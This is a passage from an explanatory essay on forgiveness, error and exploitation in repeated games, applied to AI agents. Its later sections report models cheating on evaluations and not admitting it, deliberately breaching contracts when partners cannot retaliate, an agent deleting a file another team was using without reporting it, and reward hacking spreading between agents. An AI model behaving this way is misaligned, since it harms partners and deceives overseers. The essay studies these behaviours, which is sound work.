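| 4 | cooperates | defects | B is punishing A for round 3 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | A is punishing B for an unprovoked defection |
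| 6 | cooperates | defects | B is punishing A for defecting after B had returned to cooperation |

Each agent believes it is in good standing, so neither is contrite, and they retaliate in turn as two tit-for-tat players would. The same thing happens if A's reply is garbled and A does not know it. *Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game* (Griffiths and Oren, 2023) reports a similar difference in simulations where agents used others' reputations to decide whether to help them. Errors in observing actions reduced average payoffs more than failed actions did.

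Software agents can avoid many such disagreements by reading moves from one shared log of what each agent actually did. A log does not help if they disagree about what the terms required, but an agent can guard against that by combining contrition with generosity. Forgiving a quarter of apparently unprovoked defections would eventually end the exchange in the table. The limit on safe generosity is the same as before.

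If the partner plays ordinary tit-for-tat, contrition restores cooperation only after the contrite agent's own mistakes. The contrite agent accepts one retaliation for its mistake, and the two return to cooperation. But if the partner defects by mistake, the contrite agent retaliates, the partner copies that defection, and the two keep retaliating in turn.

Another approach is to detect when the players are taking turns to defect, and break the cycle. Omega tit-for-tat counts signs of this pattern. When the count passes a threshold, it cooperates and starts counting again. It uses a second count to decide when to defect permanently against a partner that seems to move at random or repeatedly exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Omega tit-for-tat as one of the two best performers in a rerun of Axelrod's tournament about twenty years after the original. Ordinary tit-for-tat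 came fourteenth of 50 in the rerun.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, does not require the agents to agree on who is to blame. A player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. When A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The pair also recovers from a misreading, but it takes one round longer. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that the rule was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations, where successful strategies spread and new ones appear by mutation.

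The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it keeps returning to cooperation with a partner that always defects. With the running payoffs, that partner gets 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first. Over each pair of rounds, the defector gets 5 + δ and a cooperator would get 3 + 3δ, so defecting earns more whenever δ is below 1. At δ = 0.9, the defector expects a total of 31.05 points instead of 30.

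The rule can be stable with other payoffs. A defector loses R − P in the round of mutual defection that follows, so the rule deters defection if δ(R − P) is at least T − R. With the running payoffs, both differences are 2, so the condition fails for any δ below 1. Punishing for two rounds would deter defection if δ exceeded about 0.62, but the pair would then lose 9 points from each slip instead of 5.

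### Rules for agents that take turns

So far both agents have moved at the same time, but many software agents take turns, as when one delivers a file and then the other pays. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied an alternating game in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a slip in this game, but a strategy called Forgiver does. It defects once after a defection and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected a second time.

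If A defects by mistake, B defects in response, and A then defects in response to B. B has now punished once, so it cooperates, and A does too. This fails in simultaneous play because the two agents punish in different rounds. B punishes A's mistake while A is cooperating, then A punishes B's defection while B is cooperating, and the pattern repeats indefinitely.

Zagorsky and colleagues calculated average scores for 100-round games with a benefit of b = 3, a cost of c = 1 and errors in 5% of moves. Two Forgivers scored 174.8 each, compared with 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players and 106.5 for two players using win-stay, lose-shift. A permanent defector scored 148.4 against Forgiver, only a little less than a second Forgiver would have, and Forgiver lost 36.1. Forgiver keeps this advantage over defection only if the benefit is at least about 2.3 times the cost at this error rate, or more than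 twice the cost without errors.

They also let 26 simple strategies compete from 10,000 random starting mixtures, with the more successful ones spreading. When b was 3, 77% of runs ended in a mixture dominated by Forgiver. When b was 2, only 33% did, and the most common result was a population that never forgave a defection.

### How people respond when moves can go wrong

People facing this problem use rules with a longer memory than most of those above. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. It told players when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

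The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. The table shows how noise affected play when the benefit was 4 times the cost, over the last four games of each session. Leniency means continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness means cooperating again after punishing the partner.

| Chance that a move is reversed | All moves that were cooperative | Leniency | Forgiveness |
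|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many players said they had assumed a first defection was an error. Their leniency seems to have been more calculation than kindness, since players who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more likely to be lenient. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

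Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which of 20 strategies each player was using. At the highest ratio and noise level, 20% played tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and 7% played ordinary tit-for-tat. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, although it would have been stable in that treatment. Against the strategies people used, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points a game, compared with 25.4 for win-stay, lose-shift and 21.0 for permanent defection. The 20 strategies did not include contrite tit-for-tat, so the estimates do not show how many people atoned for their own errors.

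The treatment with a ratio of 2 is the closest to the running example. Adding 1 point to each of its payoffs gives 5, 3, 1 and −1, compared with 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the example. In this treatment, people were lenient 63% of the time but forgave only 18% of the time. Nearly half used strategies that waited for two or three consecutive rounds containing a defection and then never cooperated again. These strategies earned more than any others in use, about 9.0 points a game, compared with 8.7 for tit-for-tat and 8.5 for permanent defection.

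Anyone who knows about this kind of leniency can exploit it. In the running example, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation against tit-for-two-tats gets 5 and 3 points in turn and is never punished. In the experiment's closest treatment, a player who opened with a defection and then behaved leniently would have earned about 5% more than the best lenient strategy, but no one seems to have tried it. A software agent that can simulate thousands of games against a known rule is more likely to find such a strategy, which is a reason to prefer random generosity to a fixed allowance of one free defection.

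### How recent language models respond

In 2023, GPT-4 was found never to cooperate again after a single defection, but not all later models behave this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs. The table shows the share of rounds in which a model cooperated after its partner cooperated or defected in the previous round, across the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

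| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the models that cooperated readily played close to tit-for-tat and forgave defections much less often than they safely could. If two agents forgave each other's defections 4.5% of the time, a single slip would set off about 21 retaliatory defections on average. LLaMA cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which rewards a partner for defecting. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all, so forgiving it would be wasted.

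These rates probably understate how often the models would forgive an isolated slip. The opponents included programs that always defect, and it is sensible to withhold cooperation from those. The newest models also played each fixed opponent only once per game, and they knew when the game would end, which strongly affected some of them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

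GPT-5.2 also behaved much like tit-for-tat in games without a known end. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play it in repeated prisoner's dilemmas that continued with probability 0.8 after each round. When the players could not exchange messages, the model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games, and tit-for-tat best described its play in about 90% of cases. It almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in roughly three fifths of cases it was still punishing when the game ended. People punished less often and for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. But the person had defected first in nearly every game where cooperation broke down, and the method used to identify the model's strategy classified about 40% of the participants as permanent defectors. Tit-for-tat keeps punishing such a partner, so the long punishments do not show that the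 model kept punishing partners who had returned to cooperation.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports a milder reaction. When a cooperative opponent switched to defection midway through a game, the models' cooperation rate immediately fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The comparison with people is of little use because it involved only ten participants and the paper contradicts itself about whether people or models adapted faster.

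None of these three experiments included accidental defections, so the models were right to treat each defection as deliberate. The results do not show whether the models would become more lenient, as people did, if told that defections could be accidental. Until someone tests this, a designer who wants a particular rate of forgiveness can use ordinary software to draw a random number after each defection and tell the model whether to cooperate.

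## Judging from the record whether a defection was deliberate

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fixed share of defections, whatever caused them. As the record grows, B can do better by estimating the probability that A is exploiting it. B can count A's defections, see whether they continue after the first, and check whether they happen when A gains from defecting.

Asking A is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks on which they could cheat. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations.

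### How much one defection reveals

Suppose honest agents defect by mistake in 5% of rounds, exploiters defect in 30%, and one partner in ten is an exploiter. B plays a single round with A, and A defects. Among 1,000 partners, 100 are exploiters, of whom 30 defect, and 900 are honest, of whom 45 defect. So 30 of the 75 defectors are exploiters, and B should put the probability that A is an exploiter at 40%.

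For a longer record it is easier to work with odds. Before the first round, the odds that A is an exploiter are 1 to 9. Each defection multiplies them by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each cooperative move multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If A defects twice in ten rounds, the odds become

1/9 × 6² × 0.74⁸ ≈ 0.35,

which is a probability of 26%. Two defections in ten rounds are therefore less suspicious than one defection in the only round, because the eight cooperative moves count in A's favour. About six of them cancel one defection. The estimate also changes quickly with the count, from 4% after one defection in ten rounds to 74% after three.

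What B should do at 26% depends on its alternatives. If B keeps cooperating, it earns 2.85 points a round from an honest partner and 2.1 from an exploiter of this kind. Both are more than the 1 point a round it would get from permanent mutual defection. B would average 2.78 with a new partner from the same population, compared with 2.66 with A. Over the nine further rounds that B expects at δ = 0.9, replacing A would gain it about 1 point, so B should stay if it would lose more than that by finding a new partner.

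The calculation treats errors as independent, which is often wrong for software. If A's server access expires and A misses five deadlines before anyone notices, the formula counts that single fault as five defections. It multiplies the odds by 7,776 and makes an honest agent look almost certain to be an exploiter. B should count defections with a common cause as one, though it may need A's help to learn that they share a cause.

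### Punishing only an unreasonable record

B may not know how many exploiters there are or how often they defect. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, described a rule that needs only the honest error rate. In his model, a person may commit an offence deliberately or by accident, for example by leaving some income off a tax return, and the authorities cannot tell which. If they deal with each person only once, they must either punish some innocent people or leave deliberate offences unpunished, but if they deal with the same person repeatedly, they can use the record.

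Under Rubinstein's rule, the authorities punish an offence only if the person's past frequency of offences exceeds the accident rate α by more than a margin. After t periods, the margin is

√(2kα(1 − α) × ln ln t / t),

where k is any number above 1. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the average of a long series of random events strays from its expected value. It implies that an honest person will exceed the limit only a finite number of times, however long the game lasts. Deliberate offenders cannot raise their long-run average payoff, because once their frequency is over the limit, the authorities punish every further offence. In the long run, both sides therefore do as well as if nobody offended deliberately and nobody was punished.

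The margin has to shrink towards zero, but not too fast. If it stayed fixed at, say, 2 percentage points, a person could commit deliberate offences in 1% of periods forever and almost never be punished. If there were no margin, or if it shrank too fast, the authorities would keep punishing honest people forever. A margin that shrinks more slowly than Rubinstein's also works, as long as it still approaches zero.

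In notes on the paper, Rasmusen (2001) points out that the offender gains as much from an accidental offence as from a deliberate one, which makes sense for underpaid tax. The same is true in the running example, where A earns 5 points from a defection whether or not it meant to defect. Rubinstein's rule can also allow for undetected offences. If B detects only half of A's defections, it should compare the rate of defections it detects with half the honest error rate, plus a margin.

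With an honest error rate of 5%, an agent makes an average of 5 errors in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The table uses a margin of two standard deviations to show how many deliberate defections an exploiter could add to its honest errors before reaching the limit.

| Rounds | Expected honest errors | Extra defections that fit | Extra defections as a share of rounds | B's loss from them |
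|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | about 4 | 4.4% | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | about 44 | 0.44% | 131 points |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | about 436 | 0.04% | 1,308 points |

When the record becomes a hundred times longer, the rate of hidden exploitation falls to a tenth, but the total amount grows tenfold. Rubinstein can ignore that total in his proof because his players care only about their long-run average payoff. An agent that values early rounds more than late ones gains from the first few unpunished defections.

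Rubinstein's own margin is similar at these lengths. With k just above 1, it equals about 1.7 standard deviations after 100 rounds and 2.1 after 10,000. It keeps widening slowly in these units because an honest agent in an endless game would repeatedly cross any fixed number of standard deviations.

In relationships of about ten rounds, the rule can punish honest partners and catches only blatant exploiters. The two-standard-deviation limit after ten rounds is 1.9 defections, so if A has defected twice, B would punish its next defection. In the earlier example, about three quarters of partners with that record are honest, because exploiters are rare, and the rule does not account for this. The rule is also slow to detect mild exploitation. An agent that adds deliberate defections in 5% of rounds reaches the limit after about 76 rounds on average, and one that adds them in 1% of rounds takes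 about 1,900.

Counting also gives every defection the same weight. An agent could perform a thousand small tasks perfectly and then keep the payment for a large one without doing the work, and its defection rate would be 0.1%. B can limit this risk by keeping separate counts for small and large deals, but it will have few large deals to count.

### Waiting to see whether the behaviour continues

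An accident usually passes, while a change of strategy lasts. Au and Nau used this difference in the program that came third in the noisy category of the 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition. They call the technique symbolic noise detection. If B used it to judge A, it would work as follows:

1. B keeps four predictions of A's next move, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. It starts by assuming that A plays tit-for-tat.
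2. If A makes the same move several times running in the same situation, B adopts a fixed rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, A cooperates". In one illustration, three observations were enough.
3. If A then breaks the rule, B records a violation but behaves as though the rule still held.
4. The next time the same situation arises, B checks A's move again. If A follows the rule, B resets the count of violations to zero. If A breaks it again, B adds one.
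5. When the count passes a threshold, which was 4 in the best version of the program, B concludes that A has changed its behaviour. It treats its old rules as provisional and learns new ones, giving more weight to recent rounds.

Throughout, B chooses its own moves by searching ahead for the ones that would earn it most if its current predictions were right.

Suppose A defects by mistake in round 20 after a long run of cooperation. B cooperates in round 21 anyway, and so does A. In round 22, A again cooperates after mutual cooperation, so B clears the violation and does not retaliate.

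If A has switched to permanent defection, the pair never returns to mutual cooperation, so B cannot count further violations of that rule. Instead, B sees A defect several times in a row after rounds in which only A defected. This contradicts B's assumption that A plays tit-for-tat, so B drops it. B loses 1 point for each round it waits.

Because accidents sometimes come close together, Au and Nau did not simply average A's recent moves. At the competition's noise level of 10%, a player has an 84% chance of at least two accidents in a row somewhere in a 200-round game, and a 16% chance of at least three. Such a run could change a short-term average enough to make B abandon a cooperative partner.

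The best version of the program scored 408.0 points a game. Tit-for-two-tats scored 388.4 and came 30th of 165, and tit-for-tat scored 388.2 and came 33rd. Au and Nau entered nine versions with different settings, and all finished in the top 25, so the result did not depend on one lucky choice of threshold.

The program was tolerant without being easy to exploit. Against opponents outside the colluding teams, it achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, about as often as tit-for-two-tats (55%) and far more often than tit-for-tat (33%). But it cooperated with a defecting opponent in only 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two. Some of this advantage may come from the program's search for the best reply to each opponent, which the other two strategies lack.

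The technique suits opponents that behave predictably, as many of the competition's programs did. Language models are often less predictable. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after its partner had cooperated. At that rate, a model has a 58% chance of cooperating three times in a row. B could then wrongly conclude that the model follows a fixed rule, and excuse deliberate defections as accidents.

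Persistence is also a poor guide when the cause of an honest error lasts. If A has misread a deadline as noon in its own time zone instead of B's, it will deliver late every time, and B will conclude that A has changed its strategy. Au and Nau describe the opposite failure, in which their program cannot distinguish noise from the defections of a "hypocrite" that usually plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation.

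### Asking what the defection was for

Frequency and persistence show a pattern of behaviour but not the reason for it. To judge the reason, B needs a definition of intention that it can apply without access to A's thoughts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a counterfactual definition. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. By this definition, she waters them to make them grow.

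Suppose A delivers a dataset late because it sold its computing time to someone else for 5 points. If A could have had the 5 points and still delivered on time, it would have had no reason to be late, so it was late in order to get the points. If A was instead late because its server access had expired, it would still have been late even if it had been guaranteed the 5 points.

On this definition, exploiters do not usually intend to harm their partners. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. Bob knew the car would burn but did not intend it, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway. The law sometimes treats such foreseen side effects as intended. B should therefore look for a gain to A and not excuse A for lacking hostility.

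Whether an agent intended a breach depends on what it believed, and can also depend on its circumstances. An agent that misread the terms and thought it was complying did not intend a breach. If an agent withholds payment only when its partner can no longer retaliate, its good behaviour at other times is weak evidence of what it intended when it withheld payment. The full definition of intention also covers an agent that acts for several reasons, none of which would have been enough alone.

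Ward and colleagues show how to infer intentions from behaviour alone, by changing the environment and observing how the agent adapts. Their proof assumes that the agent always finds the best response to such changes, which a language model may not do. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops a related method for judging an autonomous system after it has caused harm. The method uses a record of what the system did, generates variations on the situation, and calculates an "intention quotient" for its behaviour.

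B usually cannot rerun the past, but circumstances change over a long relationship. B can therefore check whether A defects more often when defecting is more profitable or when cooperating is harder.

### Breaches of contract by language models

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, made this comparison with a test called ContractSim. In its main version, a caterer supplies a customer with pizza, pasta and soup over eleven weeks. The customer pays in six weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in the five weeks between. In four of the six environments, ingredient prices change at random, some ingredients spoil and some orders arrive incomplete. Only the caterer sees these problems, so a customer who receives too little food cannot tell whether the caterer was unlucky or saving money.

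To separate honesty from skill at bargaining, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the models 180 ready-made contracts. These varied in how likely a compliant supplier was to be able to fulfil them and in whether they had clauses that made compliance easier, such as allowing the supplier to make up a shortfall in the next delivery. The agents could not communicate or renegotiate after the contract began. Each model was instructed simply to maximise its own payoff, and played against a program that kept the contract until the other side broke it.

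The researchers also replaced the models with a compliant program, which looked for the most profitable way to keep the contract. It never broke a contract first as a customer, but it did so in 2.8% of games as a supplier. These figures estimate how often bad luck alone leads to a breach, which is the honest error rate needed for the frequency tests.

The table compares the models with this program. The last three columns classify each model's first breach. In a planning failure, the model meant to comply but lacked ingredients or cash, or did not follow its plan. In a misreading, the model believed the contract allowed what it did.

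| Role and model | Broke the contract first | Payoff compared with the compliant program | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | +$3.3 | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Customer: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | +$12.1 | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Customer: GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | +$22.3 | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Supplier: Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | +$5.0 | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
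| Supplier: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | −$8.3 | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
| Supplier: GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | +$5.7 | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

Averaged across the three models, 93.6% of customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 55.6% of suppliers'. A customer has little excuse for a breach, because it only has to pay agreed amounts out of a budget it already holds. A supplier can fail honestly by ordering too few ingredients. At the same breach rate, B should therefore be more suspicious of an agent with an easy task than of one with a hard task.

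A partner who cannot read an agent's reasoning can still infer its motive from the timing of a breach. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier could no longer respond. If missed payments were random errors, about one in six would be the final payment.

Profit is also a useful clue. Gemini earned less as a supplier than the compliant program did, and most of its breaches were planning failures. Opus earned more, and nearly all of its breaches were deliberate. In one game, Opus delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped. But a profitable breach may still be an accident. GPT-5.6 Sol gained slightly more than Opus as a supplier, although only half of its breaches were deliberate.

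Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that difficulty does not drive the models' breaches of contract. The models broke contracts about as often when a compliant supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance. Clauses that made compliance easier did not reduce breaches either.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. An agent that plans badly will fail at easy contracts as well as hard ones, so a constant breach rate does not rule out honest error. The hard contracts may also not have been very hard in practice. The main experiments used only one seed, or starting point, for the random events, and those events were probably more favorable than average, because the compliant supplier failed in only 2.8% of games, far less often than expected from the estimated chances of success.

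Changing the incentives gave clearer evidence. When the prompts forbade the models to break a contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models' payoffs generally fell too. Greater care could explain some of the improvement, but if all the breaches had been honest errors, the prospect of dealing with the same partner again would not have reduced them so much.

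The classification of motives is less certain than the breach rates. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the motives in a single pass, using each model's reasoning and its record of orders, deliveries and payments. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. The classification also leaves out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because there was no usable reasoning for them. A trading partner would rarely have access to an agent's reasoning, so this method is closer to an audit than to judging from the public record.

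### Strategic default in the coffee trade

The difficulty of keeping a promise and the profit from breaking it often rise together. If the price of computing time doubles, an agent that promised to process data for a fixed fee will find it harder to keep its promise, and will also gain more by selling its computing time to someone else. If the agent breaks its promise then, it could be because it was unable to keep it or because it chose the profit.

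Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, separated deliberate defaults from unavoidable ones by comparing two kinds of contract. Some coffee mills sell in advance at a fixed price, while others agree on a price that follows the market. When the market price rises unexpectedly, a mill with a fixed-price contract could earn more by defaulting and selling its coffee elsewhere. A mill with a market-linked contract gains nothing by defaulting, because its buyer already pays the higher price. If higher prices led to defaults by making it harder for mills to perform, defaults should rise under both kinds of contract.

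Unexpected price rises increased defaults on fixed-price contracts but not on market-linked ones. To rule out production trouble as the cause, Blouin and Macchiavello also looked at price rises around the time of delivery, after the mills had made their production decisions. They estimated that roughly half of all defaults were strategic.

That is close to the 55.6% for suppliers in ContractSim, but the agreement means little because the goods, incentives and methods all differ. The coffee study uses only contract terms, prices and defaults, which a trading partner or marketplace could also observe. But it estimates the share of strategic defaults in a large group and cannot identify which mill defaulted on purpose.

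A marketplace for agents could create the same comparison by randomly assigning fixed or market-linked prices to contracts. If an agent breaks only its fixed-price contracts, and only after prices rise, it probably does so for profit. Collecting that evidence takes many contracts and several price changes. Market-linked contracts also remove the incentive to defect when prices rise, so a buyer that can bear the price risk may prefer to use them for every contract.

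### How suspicious to be at the start

The first example assumed that one partner in ten was an exploiter. With AI agents, B can start from a better figure if it knows which model it is dealing with. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

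GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures for Claude and Grok in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last two columns repeat the earlier calculation with each model's cheating rate instead of the assumed one in ten.

| Model | Cheating rate | Suspicion after a defection in the only round | Suspicion after two defections in ten rounds |
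|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 34% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 58% | 42% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 86% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 91% | 84% |

These percentages are only a rough guide, because they measure the share of test runs in which a model cheats on a task, not the share of its agents that would exploit a partner by breaking a contract. OpenAI's newest models have the lowest cheating rates, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol broke nine in ten of its contracts as a customer when instructed to maximise its payoff. An agent's instructions may matter as much as its model, and B usually cannot see them.

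The setting also matters. Sajja and Zimmermann repeated their catering game with a story about hosting AI models, changing the names and multiplying all amounts of money by 1,000 but leaving the game otherwise the same. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 57% of the hosting games and 32% of the catering games.

Recent contact with cheaters can make an even larger difference. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If B took the network rates as its starting suspicion, a single defection in the only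 round would raise its estimate from 44% to about 83%, or from 2% to about 11%.

A high starting suspicion hurts honest agents. If an honest agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash slips in its first round, B's estimate of the probability that it is an exploiter rises to 91%. The agent would need 15 rounds without a defection to bring that down to 10%, and with an error rate of 5% it is more likely than not to slip again during those rounds. Many relationships will end before the estimate falls that far, so the agent needs a faster way to show that it is honest.

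## Setting the price of an apology

An honest agent can regain B's trust faster if, after a defection, it does something an exploiter would not do. A verbal apology is too easy, because the agent loses no points by making it. If B accepts every verbal apology, A can defect and apologise in every round, earning 5 points each time instead of 3 while B gets 0. B therefore has to ignore verbal apologies, including honest ones.

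A payment makes the apology harder to abuse. As with a fee agreed in advance, a price above 2 points removes the gain from defecting, and a price of 3 also covers B's loss. If A pays a round late, the price has to exceed 2/δ, or 2.22 at δ = 0.9, because A gives less weight to later payments. But unlike with an enforced fee, A decides after the defection whether to pay, and B can learn something from that decision.

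How much B learns from A's payment depends on what share of honest agents and what share of exploiters would pay. Suppose A defects in the only round so far and B puts the probability that A is an exploiter at 40%, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that all honest agents would pay. If all exploiters would pay too, A's payment leaves the estimate at 40%. If only half of the exploiters would pay, the estimate falls to 25%, and if none would, it falls to zero.

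### Who is willing to pay

Both kinds of agent pay the same price for an apology, so any difference in their willingness to pay has to come from how often they expect to defect again and how much they value the future. Let p be the price and q the share of rounds in which A defects. Suppose B keeps cooperating as long as A pays for each defection, and both defect for good once A refuses. A then averages 3 + q(2 − p) points a round if it pays and 1 if it does not. Paying is worthwhile if

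p ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × [2 + q(2 − p)].

The table gives the highest price that A would pay.

| Share of rounds in which A defects | Highest price at δ = 0.9 | Highest price at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 2.99 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 2.93 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2.69 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 2.40 |

At δ = 0.9, an honest agent that makes a mistake in 5% of rounds would pay any price up to 13, and a permanent defector would refuse any price above 3.6. A price of 5 therefore separates them. At a price of 3, the defector would pay too, because it would still keep 2 points a round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. B would lose nothing, since the payments cover its losses, and A would have earned more by cooperating. An exploiter that responds to incentives should stop exploiting at any price above 2, so B needs the higher price only to identify agents that keep defecting even when cooperating would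 earn them more.

At δ = 0.6, prices between 2.4 and 2.93 separate the honest agent from the exploitative one. At this δ, even the honest agent would refuse to compensate B in full.

A's payment is better evidence of whether it plans to cooperate than of why it defected. An exploiter that has decided to cooperate from now on gains as much from restored cooperation as an honest agent does, so it will pay as much. An agent whose task ends tomorrow has no reason to pay, even if its defection was an accident.

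If B receives the whole payment, a price above 3 also lets B gain by provoking slips or reporting ones that never happened. At a price of 5, for example, B ends up with 5 points from a round in which A defected and only 3 from a round of cooperation. The agents can avoid this by giving B 3 points and sending the other 2 to a third party.

### Apologies in evolving populations

Several researchers have studied apologies in simulated populations, where players imitate those who earn more. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues used a game in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 and its partner receives 2. Defecting once against a cooperator therefore gains a player 1, which corresponds to the gain of 2 in the running example. Moves went wrong 5% of the time, and games lasted ten rounds on average.

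Han and colleagues proposed a strategy that pays 1 to arrange an agreement before the first round. Under the agreement, a player who defects while the other cooperates must apologise by paying the other player 2. If the defector refuses, the relationship ends and it owes a penalty of 2.5. They compared this strategy with one that apologises in the same way but makes no agreement, so nobody pays a penalty for refusing. The table shows how much of the time each strategy dominated the population.

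| Strategy | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, and apologise for mistakes | 75% | 23% |
| Defect and never apologise, but accept others' apologies | 6% | 48% |
| Defect and always apologise | 5% | 8% |
| Always defect, and refuse any agreement | 10% | 18% |
| Other strategies | 4% | 2% |

The price of the apology and the penalty for refusing to make one deter different kinds of cheat. The honest strategy has the advantage over players who defect and always apologise only if the price exceeds the cost of cooperating plus a small allowance for arranging the agreement, which comes to about 1.08 with these numbers. Raising the price does nothing against players who never apologise. They lose their advantage only if the penalty is above about 2.15. Without a penalty, honest apologisers could do as well as them only if the benefit of cooperation was more than six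 times its cost, and tit-for-tat already does well in games that easy.

The best price was also higher with agreements than without them, and it rose with the benefit of cooperation. Han and colleagues then added tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift to the population. The strategy that combines agreements and apologies was the most common at noise levels up to 20%. Without it, permanent defectors took over.

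In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues also let players choose how to behave after an agreement broke down. When nobody could apologise, the most successful players cooperated until the first breach, collected the penalty and then defected for the rest of the game. This kind of revenge displaced tit-for-tat and increased cooperation overall, because it made agreements worth keeping.

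Adding apologies helped only within a range of prices. Cooperation again cost 1 and brought the partner 2, and the penalty for breaking an agreement was 4. The results depended on the price as follows:

- Below 1, players who defected and apologised over and over took over the population. There was less cooperation than when nobody could apologise.
- Between 1 and 4, players who cooperated, apologised for mistakes and forgave others did best.
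- Above 4, these players remained the most successful for a while, but at a price of about 7, with 10% of moves going wrong, revenge became the better strategy again.

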